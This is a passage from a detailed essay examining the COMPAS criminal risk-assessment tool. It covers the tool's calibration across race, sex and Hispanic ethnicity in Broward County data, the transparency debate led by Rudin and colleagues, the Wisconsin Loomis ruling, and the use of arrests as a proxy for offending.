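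The violent score does less well than Flores and colleagues suggest. Among people rated high risk for violence, 47 percent of black defendants and 38 percent of white ones had a new violent arrest. Black defendants had 1.24 times the odds of such an arrest as white defendants with the same score, age and sex. Flores and colleagues treat this as no difference because it is not statistically significant by their standard. But their fit statistics imply that adding race improves the model by more than chance would usually explain (p is about 0.02). That meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the much stricter 0.001 they recommend for large samples. They also advise readers to look at the size of a difference more than its significance, and a 24 percent difference in odds is not trivial. It is also unclear why they report a sample of 3,967 people, since ProPublica's file for violent recidivism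 has only 3,377 black and white defendants.

The violent score's error, if it is one, runs the opposite way from ProPublica's accusation. The same score goes with more violent arrests among black defendants, so relative to white defendants it understates their risk. (This assumes that arrests measure violence equally well for both races, which critics of rearrest data dispute.)

Flores and colleagues' data also include the rearrested people whom ProPublica kept by mistake, so the percentages in their table are too high. Removing them should hardly change the AUCs, because Barenstein's correction leaves both error rates almost unchanged.

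### An earlier check in the same county

A study that predates the dispute offers better evidence for Northpointe and does not make ProPublica's mistake. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) followed 5,575 people whom the Broward jail had released before trial in 2009. The researchers were criminologists at Florida State University with no stake in Northpointe, but they prepared the study for the sheriff's office, which was already using COMPAS.

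They compared rearrest rates at each risk level and did not calculate AUCs. The longest follow-up was twelve months, which covered 2,518 people. These are the shares who had a new arrest for any offence in that time:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 39% | 59% |
| Black | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| Hispanic | 13% | 30% | 47% |
| Men | 20% | 42% | 62% |
| Women | 11% | 20% | 51% |

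The black and white rows are almost identical for low and medium risk. The four-point difference at high risk is small, given that the group has 390 people of all races. Blomberg and colleagues called the tool's accuracy "equivalent" across races only for the first month after release. At six and twelve months they found slightly higher accuracy for black defendants, because the gap between low-risk and high-risk people was wider in that group.

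The violent score again fits less well. Among people rated medium risk for violence, 7.6 percent of black defendants and 3.0 percent of white defendants were arrested for a violent offense within a year. These rates are rough because only 170 people in the whole twelve-month group had such an arrest, but the difference is in the same direction as the one Flores and colleagues found six years later.

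### Women

Northpointe's principle should hold for any group, but it clearly fails for women. Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5 percent of the women rated high risk in Broward were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. This gap of almost 14 points is far larger than any between black and white defendants with the same label for general recidivism.

The sheriff's office had been able to see the problem since 2010. In Blomberg and colleagues' table, about 20 percent of women rated medium risk had a new arrest, about the same as men rated low risk. Only 765 people in the sample were women, but at twelve months their rate was well below the men's at every risk level. Blomberg and colleagues noted that Broward's version of COMPAS had no separate calibration for men and women. Northpointe sold a version for women, but ProPublica found that the county was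 still not using it for the defendants scored in 2013 and 2014.

The same pattern appears in the model that Flores and colleagues used to clear the score of racial bias. Women's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times those of men with the same race, age and score. If a man has an even chance of a new arrest, a woman with the same race, age and score has a chance of about 38 percent. The ratio for race was 1.09, much closer to 1, so by the test they applied to race, the general score is biased against women. They discuss only race, although Lowenkamp had been studying how a federal risk tool works for women.

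ProPublica's regression also suggests that women were 19.4 percent more likely to be rated medium or high risk than men with the same age, race, prior offences and later arrests.

Ranking women only against other women, which is Northpointe's default, would not solve this. If women's raw scores are generally lower, a woman can reach decile 8 with a raw score that would put a man in decile 6. Her 8 means that she is riskier than most women, and a judge who reads it as the same risk as a man's 8 will overestimate her risk. Preventing that error would require a formula that takes sex into account, or a report that gives the rearrest rate for each sex next to the score.

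### Hispanic defendants

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about black and white defendants. Melissa Hamilton, who taught law and criminal justice at the University of Surrey, tested the scores on Hispanic defendants in the same Broward files. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared them with all the other defendants.

Of the people rated high risk for general recidivism, 57 percent of Hispanic defendants had a new arrest, compared with 75 percent of the others. Hispanic defendants rated high risk were rearrested hardly more often than those rated medium risk, so a judge learned almost nothing extra about them from the higher rating. On the violent scale, 8 percent of Hispanic defendants rated medium risk had a new violent arrest, compared with 27 percent of the others. That 8 percent was lower than the rate for Hispanic defendants rated low risk.

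Hamilton then used the same kind of model as Flores and colleagues. For general recidivism, the line for Hispanic defendants is flatter (p = 0.015), so the score is less predictive for them and overstates their risk most at the top of the scale. For violent recidivism, the line is about as steep but lower (p = 0.04), so the score overstates their risk throughout. Neither result would meet the 0.001 threshold that Flores and colleagues wanted, but an 18-point difference among people rated high risk is much larger than any difference between black and white defendants.

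Hamilton argues that the score is unfair to Hispanic defendants on both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, so readers need not choose between them. The evidence is stronger on Northpointe's measure. The high-risk label overstates the risk of the Hispanic defendants who get it, but relatively few do. Only 14 percent of the Hispanic defendants who were rearrested had been rated high risk, less than half the share among other defendants who were rearrested. Hamilton counts this low rate as unfair to Hispanic defendants, but ProPublica treated the same kind of error as leniency when the defendants were white. Hispanic defendants who were not rearrested were also slightly less likely than others to have been rated high risk.

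ProPublica's file for general recidivism has only 894 people who were neither black nor white, and its file for violent recidivism has 643. Hispanic defendants are just part of each group. In Hamilton's chart of the violent score, the Hispanic rearrest rate falls to zero at decile 7, climbs at 8 and 9, and returns to zero at 10. These swings probably occur because each decile has only a handful of people.

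Blomberg and colleagues' earlier sample supports Hamilton on general recidivism. Hispanic defendants rated medium risk had fewer new arrests than black or white ones at all six follow-up periods, from one month to twelve. The comparison is less reliable for high-risk defendants, because the twelve-month group included fewer than 30 Hispanic people at that level. Contrary to Hamilton's result, the violent score seemed to distinguish levels of risk better among Hispanic defendants than among other groups, but that finding also depends on fewer than 30 high-risk people.

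Hamilton thinks cultural differences are the likely cause, but the files contain no measure of culture. Another possibility is that some Hispanic defendants moved away or left the country. ProPublica took new arrests from one county's records, so it would have missed any arrests elsewhere.

Apart from Northpointe's 2009 study, all these comparisons come from Broward County, and the newest scores in them date from 2014. Severson's 2026 validation in New Mexico does not add to this evidence, because it tested whether COMPAS predicts misconduct inside the jail, not new arrests after release.

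In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which Hamilton discusses, an Indigenous prisoner challenged a risk tool other than COMPAS because no one had validated it on Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that using the tool on Indigenous prisoners was unjust without evidence that it was free of cultural bias.

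## The case against a long and secret questionnaire

ProPublica and Northpointe chose different measures of fairness, and each was largely right about its own. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, think this argument has stalled because no single definition of fairness is correct and the rival definitions conflict. They would rather press for a formula that anyone can read, which a court or legislature could simply require. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on prediction rules short enough for a judge to memorise. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper with six invited commentaries, one from Northpointe, and a rejoinder. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a rival risk tool with a public formula, paid for part of the research.

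### Transparency as a kind of fairness

Rudin and colleagues argue that people can debate a formula's fairness more easily when they can see it, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. Their example is a crude rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. In Broward County the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white ones, so the rule flags a larger share of black defendants. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white ones. The rule is biased by ProPublica's test, though less so than COMPAS, but anyone who sees the rule and the ages can tell why. People can then debate whether a court should hold youth against a defendant, which requires no statistical training.

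Rudin and colleagues also regard transparency as a form of fairness in its own right. They think it unfair to let an error-prone system shape someone's life without giving that person an explanation he can check. A version of COMPAS that met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness could still get one man's score wrong, and he would have no way to show it.

The claim that openness would make debate easier is only partly convincing. Larson and colleagues, Flores and colleagues and Hamilton all measured COMPAS's errors from scores and arrest records, without the formula. But secrecy made the errors harder to explain. To test whether race affected the score, Larson and colleagues had to guess how the score depends on age, and Rudin and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct part of the formula, believe the guess was wrong. The claim that a defendant should be able to check his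 own score doesn't depend on whether secrecy hinders debate.

Against COMPAS in particular, the argument has three premises:

1. A long form invites mistakes.
2. A secret formula hides them.
3. A short public formula predicts new arrests about as well.

Rudin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that with more than 100 questions, even a 1 percent error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. At that rate, if errors are independent, a form with 137 items has a 75 percent chance of at least one wrong entry and a 40 percent chance of two or more. Most of the entries can't change a given recidivism score, since by the paper's count each of the two scores uses at most 26 items besides the ages. Even so, nearly one person in four (about 23 percent) would have at least one error among those 26.

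The second premise is that a mistake on the form can be hard to contest. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole, found an error on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed his score.

The third premise, that a short rule predicts about as well as COMPAS, matters most. If COMPAS predicted much better, courts might reasonably accept some typing errors and a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies, some of them on the Broward data, in which simple models using age and past crimes did as well as complicated ones. They also use these results to answer the usual defence of trade secrets, that companies won't invest in research without them. They accept that COMPAS took years of painstaking work, but argue that academics will build equally accurate tools at no cost to the courts.

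If the three premises hold, the length and secrecy bring no benefit to set against the harm they do. Rudin and colleagues say that COMPAS may wrong almost everyone involved in the justice system. Some of these harms come from the secrecy and some from the length, so they need different remedies:

| Who | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | A typing error can cost them parole or lengthen a sentence, and they can't check the score for mistakes or bias | A public formula would expose errors, and a shorter form would contain fewer |
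| The public | A score that is too low can help to free a dangerous person | The same |
| Taxpayers and courts | They pay for long interviews and for scores they could get more cheaply | A shorter form and a free tool |
| People who answer the questions | They give up private details, such as a family's crimes or poverty, that the forecast may not need | A shorter form |

A formula's length does not determine whether it is public. equivant says that the COMPAS risk score has only six inputs, yet the company has withheld their weights. Publishing every weight in COMPAS would not shorten its questionnaire. The Public Safety Assessment, backed by Arnold, is both short, with nine factors, and public. *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020), a presentation to a subcommittee of the New Mexico Legislature, puts this tool and COMPAS at opposite ends of a spectrum of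 transparency.

Mistakes can happen with a short form too. In a California case that Rudin and colleagues describe, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant murdered a bystander while awaiting trial.

The questions about private matters also raise a legal objection. Some COMPAS items ask for opinions, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and Karp (2023) argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars courts from using abstract beliefs at sentencing. This objection would still apply if the formula were published.

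### *State v. Loomis*

Most of the litigation has been about secrecy. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not let companies withhold evidence from criminal defendants by claiming it is a trade secret. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from exploiting a company's work, and a defendant is not a competitor. A judge can protect the company by ordering the defence not to share the material.

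The best-known case began in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, saying he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them.

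Loomis's presentence report included COMPAS results that rated him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nonetheless told the judge that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

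Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge can't tell whether the software is comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The appeal reached Wisconsin's highest court, which ruled in July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica published its article.

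The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addresses three claims under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Loomis first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a secret calculation. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the cases differed because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges while on probation, and he could have challenged any wrong answers.

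The list would have helped Loomis find a wrong entry about his record, but not work out how much the entry mattered. The risk formulas also use answers about school and work.

Loomis also argued that a sentence must fit the individual, and that COMPAS instead compares the defendant with a group. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but it allowed judges to weigh the score alongside other evidence. It quoted a warning from Wisconsin's corrections department that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

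The third claim was that the software takes sex into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis believed COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compares men only with men and women only with women. The justices left this unresolved. They held that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him.

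No justice dissented, and Loomis did not get a new hearing, but the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. They may, however, use a low score to keep someone out of prison. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a judge who treats a high score as evidence against probation has come close to using it as a reason for prison.

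The court also required every presentence report with COMPAS results to carry written warnings that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or determines the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
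- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

Calling the norm group a "national sample" was generous, since more than half the people in it were New York probationers. In a law journal article on the case, Katherine Freeman complained that the court had offered "only a series of warning labels". A judge can learn from the warnings that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so she can't use them to correct it.

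In separate opinions, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the software worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to submit a brief explaining it, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

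Loomis's case was a poor test of whether secrecy hides errors, because he never claimed there was an error. His lawyers wrote in their *Reply Brief* (2015) that no court should use COMPAS at any sentencing, and that inaccurate information about him was not the issue. At the hearing, his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool.

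These weaknesses hurt Loomis again when he appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) limited the question to whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Supreme Court then asked the federal government for its view. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government replied that risk scores raise "novel constitutional questions" that might merit review in a future case. It advised against hearing this one because Wisconsin had approved only narrow uses and Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway. The court declined to hear the appeal on 26 June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

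That same month the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled for a defendant whose trial judge had refused to let him see his full results on the Level of Service Inventory, the older tool that Northpointe's founder had set out to improve on. The two rulings are compatible because Loomis had seen his answers and wanted the formula, while the Kansas defendant had not seen his answers.

### Northpointe's reply

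Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf. The rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quotes their claim that every agency using the tools "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes" and responds that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. Rudin and colleagues add that defendants receive only a statement that the calculation is proprietary. This is not quite right, since Loomis also received the 21 questions and answers.

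The Loomis case does support the critics of secrecy in another way, because the state's lawyers could not tell the justices much about how the software worked, even though Wisconsin's corrections department was a Northpointe customer. If the department did have full access to the software, the court did not get the benefit of it.

Jackson and Mendoza also accused the critics of conflating "complexity of method, complexity of model, interpretability, and secrecy". The method is the procedure that searches the data for a good formula, and the model is the formula it finds. A model is interpretable if a person can follow it, and secret if nobody outside the company may see it. One of the simple rules that Rudin and colleagues cite came from a branch-and-bound search, which works through a vast number of candidate rules and discards whole batches that can't contain the best one. Northpointe objected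 that this search is neither simple nor interpretable.

The rejoinder argues that only the model's complexity matters, because the model makes the predictions. The search produced a rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check in a few seconds whether this rule applies to him, however long the computer took to find it.

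Separating complexity from secrecy helps Northpointe in one respect. According to the rejoinder, the company described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs, a simple kind of model. The charge that the risk formula itself is too complex then looks weak, and secrecy becomes the main objection. Rudin and colleagues ask why a company would fight in court to protect something so ordinary, and why anyone needs a company to build it. They also report that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they call "a big change". A patent would let defendants read the formula while stopping competitors from using it.

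Northpointe's best argument for the form's length is that most of it has nothing to do with risk. Jackson and Mendoza said COMPAS is a set of many scores, each with its own purpose and a basis in criminological theory. Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania, another commentator, also thought Rudin and colleagues had neglected COMPAS's role in assessing needs. In its web article *Risk/Needs Assessments*, equivant says that giving everyone the same treatment works no better than ignoring needs. A probation officer can't use a rule based on age and prior offences to identify who needs housing or drug treatment.

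Rudin and colleagues reply that they did recognise this role but doubt that it takes more than 130 questions. They object especially to questions about which relatives have committed crimes or used drugs, since these collect information on people who are not being assessed. They prefer questions like the one already on the form that asks whether the person thinks he might benefit from drug treatment. They suggest that one or two good questions might be enough for each programme, but concede that nobody will know until someone tries. Their evidence that short models work as well covers only the risk scores, not the needs scales, so their case for cutting most of the form is unproven.

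### Would a public formula be enough?

In the commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that transparency is fundamentally important but argues that a simple public formula does not provide enough of it. She points out that algorithms influence decisions about bail or parole but do not make them. A judge combines the risk estimate with other considerations in a way that no equation describes. Even if everyone knew how a score of 7 was calculated, they might not know why one judge jails people with that score and another releases them.

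She also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model, and that fairness may sometimes require giving up simplicity. Rudin and colleagues answered that many different models usually predict about equally well, so a developer can look for one that is both simple and fair. They suggested that ProPublica would not have investigated COMPAS if the public had known that it was a simple function of age and criminal record. This is speculation, because Black defendants would still have received more false alarms than white defendants, and a newsroom could have reported that.

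Shawn Bushway of the RAND Corporation worried that scores based only on criminal history ignore what a person has done since, such as completing a programme for released prisoners. Rudin and colleagues said they had never recommended basing decisions on age and criminal history alone. They want the judge to see what the formula has already counted and then consider what it leaves out.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, found it ironic that the Wisconsin court in Loomis relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, when a judge knows no more than the defence about how the software calculates it. Suppose a defendant has just finished drug treatment. A judge who can't see how many points he got for his age or his arrests can't tell how much weight to give the treatment. She can ignore the score and rely on her own judgement, or largely accept a number she can't explain. Rudin and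 colleagues add that a judge's reasoning is a black box too, so scrapping COMPAS without a transparent replacement would only replace one black box with another.

Garrett and Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University both noted that COMPAS is unusual. In an extract reprinted in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, Garrett says that many common risk tools are neither secret nor particularly complex. Findings about COMPAS in one Florida county therefore do not discredit risk scores in general. Garrett was more worried about secrecy elsewhere in criminal justice, such as in software for face recognition and for analysing mixed DNA samples.

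The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which Garrett directs, raised the issue again in *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024). It urged law enforcement to follow new federal rules that required agencies to test AI systems before relying on them, but noted that the rules did not address whether anyone could interpret a system used in a high-risk setting.

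## The case against scoring people by rearrest at all

Some critics think courts should not use any formula that predicts arrests, including a short public one of the kind Rudin and colleagues recommend. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers fit their formulas to arrests, and police look harder for crime in some places than in others. Publishing the weights would not correct for this uneven policing, and neither would a fairness test that relies on the same arrest records.

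These critics also doubt that courts should forecast crime at all. That objection would apply even if police caught every offender, whereas their objection about arrests depends on facts that researchers can partly check.

### How a calibrated score can still mislead

Suppose that groups A and B have 600 people each, and that in each group 180 people commit a new offence within two years. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol group A's streets more. A company then fits a risk score to the arrests. Its formula leaves out group membership but counts past arrests, and people in group A have more of those for the same past conduct. The result could look like this:

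| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-risk label** | 400 | 100 |
| Have a new arrest | 80 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Commit a new offence | 160 (40%) | 80 (80%) |
| **Low-risk label** | 200 | 500 |
| Have a new arrest | 10 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Commit a new offence | 20 (10%) | 100 (20%) |

This score fully meets Northpointe's standard, because people with the same label are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. Although the two groups offend at the same rate, four times as many people in group A as in group B have the higher-risk label. Of the 420 people in each group who commit no new offence, 240 in group A and 20 in group B have that label.

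The arithmetic behind this is short. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, for people with score $s$ in group $g$,

$$P(\text{arrest} \mid s, g) = P(\text{offence} \mid s, g) \times P(\text{arrest} \mid \text{offence}, s, g)$$

If a score is calibrated for rearrest, people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest in both groups. If police catch group A's offenders twice as often, people in group A must be half as likely to offend as people in group B with the same score.

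ProPublica's test would suggest bias against group A, because 63 percent of the people without a new arrest in that group have the higher-risk label, against 14 percent in group B. But that test also uses arrests to determine who reoffended. Of the 320 people in group A who had the higher-risk label but no new arrest, 80 did commit a new offence, as did 60 of the 80 such people in group B. Moving the cutoffs until the two rates match would equalise the rate of mistakes about arrests, but not necessarily the rate of mistakes about crime.

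Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how easily missing arrests could upset the finding that COMPAS is calibrated. They took the Broward data, treated black defendants' arrests as a full record of their crimes, and assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without police noticing. If just 30 of the more than 2,000 white defendants had done so, spread across deciles 6 to 8, the general score would fail a standard statistical test. If all of them had scored 8, 20 would be enough. These numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because a small bias can make a score fail such a test and decile 8 already had the widest gap between the races. Still, passing the test on arrests is weak evidence that the score is calibrated for crime.

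Northpointe's defenders attribute the racial gap in false positive rates to the difference in rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues supposed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates equal. Even then, the racial gaps in error rates do not close, and under most assumptions about who these people were, they widen. For example, a white man who had a low-risk score of 2 and reoffended without being caught would count as a missed reoffender instead of a correct prediction. Nobody knows how many such people there were in Broward, or whether there were any.

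The same method can also make an apparent bias disappear. On Pennsylvania sentencing records, a score the researchers built overestimated white offenders' risk of a new arrest. If about 1,000 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being detected, that would be enough to account for the overestimate.

### How well arrests stand in for offending

How often police make an arrest, and for whom, is easiest to study for violent crime, because the victim has usually seen the attacker. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, then allowed for crimes that never reach the police. They used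 a national survey that asks households about crimes they have suffered and whether the police knew. These are the shares of crimes that ended in an arrest:

| | Known to police, white offender | Known to police, black offender | All crimes (estimate), white offender | All crimes (estimate), black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 22% | 18% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
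| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Rape (estimate: all sex offences) | 27% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | – | – |
| All of these | 56% | 42% | 21% | 17% |

Police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white, the opposite of the gap critics worry about, and much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In Nashville and its surroundings, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. In each place, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for half of Tennessee's simple assaults with a black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white one, so the statewide arrest rates differ by 20 percentage points.

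Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why police forces that deal with more black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. The rates for all crimes, 21 and 17 percent, are rougher estimates, with standard errors of 7 and 5 percentage points. When the researchers compared similar crimes, only the gap for robbery remained.

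Arrest records therefore probably don't exaggerate black people's violent offending relative to white people's, so this part of the critics' case looks weak. Florida was not among the 16 states, but if Broward followed the same pattern, the violent COMPAS score would understate black defendants' risk by more than Flores and colleagues' figures suggest.

Arrests are a poor measure of violence in other ways. About four in five violent crimes lead to no arrest, so many people whom researchers count as successes after release may have committed violent crimes. An arrest is also more likely if the victim was injured or the attacker was the victim's partner, so a formula fitted to arrests will give those kinds of violence extra weight.

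Drug offences fit the critics' account much better. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, divided the number of marijuana incidents police recorded from 2017 to 2019 by the number of days people used the drug, as estimated from a national survey. In about 70 percent of 2,083 counties, this rate was more than twice as high for black users as for white users.

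Some of the racial gap in marijuana arrests reflects how people buy the drug. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, 35 percent of black users had last bought marijuana in a public place and 30 percent from a stranger, compared with 20 and 16 percent of white users. When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell from 1,494 to 574. More than a quarter of counties still had a large gap. The adjustment also raises the question of what counts as bias, because a person who has no private place to buy is easier to catch but no more dangerous.

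This objection therefore applies more strongly to Northpointe's general recidivism score than to its violent score, because the general score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, including drug offences. Nobody outside the company can measure the effect directly, because the COMPAS formula is secret. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) measured it for four scores with published formulas, but had to leave out COMPAS. Two of the scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the short tool backed by Arnold Ventures. The others are a Virginia pretrial tool and a British reconviction scale.

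The researchers took 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, as a share of each scale's range, than white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many crimes go without an arrest in each demographic group, and assigned simulated undetected crimes to the 10,000 people. When they matched people on all crimes, detected and simulated, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. On the PSA's six-point scale for new crime, that gap is about a third of a point.

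This is evidence that matching people on arrests can hide a disparity, but the size of the disparity depends on assumptions. Zilka and colleagues could not measure how undetected crimes cluster among particular people, and they applied national arrest rates to one Texas county. The disparity persisted when they varied these assumptions. They think unequal arrests for drugs and drunk driving are a likely cause of the disparity in the new-crime score, which would also explain why the results for violent crime are so different.

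Reweighting the data could in principle correct for unequal arrests, but it would need a second source on who commits crimes, such as a victim survey. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, suggests this in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, but knew of no existing tool that did it.

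### Forecasting risk or lowering it

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that the debate about bias and accuracy misses the main question of what risk assessment is for. In the 1920s, American clinicians assessed offenders in order to choose a treatment for them. By the 1970s many officials had concluded that no treatment worked, and formulas based on age and criminal record replaced these assessments. Such formulas can identify people to lock up but cannot show what would help them, since nobody can change their age or their past. Later tools, including COMPAS, added needs such as work and drug treatment.

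Barabas and colleagues object that the purpose of risk assessment changed but its statistical methods did not. Regression finds factors that tend to accompany a new arrest, whether or not they cause it. Suppose unemployed people are arrested more often. A job might keep them out of trouble, or heavy drinking might be causing both the unemployment and the arrests, in which case finding them work would achieve little. Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning only to suggest possible causes, then test these with methods designed to estimate the effect of an intervention. This is a sensible way to evaluate the COMPAS needs scales, but it is less help to a judge who must make an immediate bail decision.

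Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, points out that jail itself changes what people do. Releasing a defendant always makes a crime in the next few months more likely, so a tool that forecasts only crime always counts against release. It ignores the harms of detention: people jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty and to get long sentences, and imprisonment makes later offending more likely. Green, who supports the movement to abolish prisons, judges reforms by whether they reduce imprisonment by addressing its causes. Someone who rejects that goal can still accept that a release decision should not rest on a forecast alone.

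Green also argues that the tools shift discretion rather than remove it. Someone has to decide what risk means and where "high" begins, and among American tools the rearrest rate in the top category can be as low as 3.8 percent. Staff also influence the answers. In one study that Green cites, practitioners played down risk factors for minority defendants with minor offences and interpreted information more harshly for people accused of sexual or violent crimes. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several defendants who had been released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the tool. The revised tool recommended detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their score.

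The Partnership on AI took a more moderate view after consulting dozens of its member organisations. Its report lists ten requirements for risk tools and describes them as largely unfulfilled. The first is that the data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records don't meet this requirement if the aim is to predict crime. Another is that a tool must not combine different outcomes in one score, because a defendant who may forget a court date needs a different response, such as a reminder, from one who may hurt someone. Northpointe's bail score combines missed court dates and new felony arrests. Other requirements cover margins of error, training for users and openness about data and algorithms.

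Nearly all the experts the Partnership consulted thought existing tools were not good enough to help detain anyone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. The report accepts that courts might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison.

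### Judges predict too

If a court scraps its risk tool, the judge still has to guess how dangerous a defendant is. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, note that the harms people attribute to risk tools can also come from a judge's private opinion that a defendant is dangerous. Researchers including Sarah Desmarais, Jennifer Skeem and Sharad Goel defend risk tools, arguing that unaided judgement is less accurate and less consistent. Zilka and colleagues, who are critical of the tools, acknowledge research in which statistical predictions beat those of judges and probation officers working from the same information.

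This reply also weakens the argument from biased arrests. A judge without a score still has the defendant's arrest record and may give it more weight than a formula would, and nobody can check how much weight she gives it. A court that stopped using scores would also need something to use instead. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* describes how courts turned to these tools while looking for a replacement for money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they can't pay.

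However, studies that compare formulas with judges usually score both by arrests, so "more accurate" means better at predicting arrests. The Partnership on AI considers "better than judges" too low a standard when other reforms are available, and would have legislators compare risk tools with those reforms. Better forecasts also do little good unless judges use them.

### What judges do with the scores

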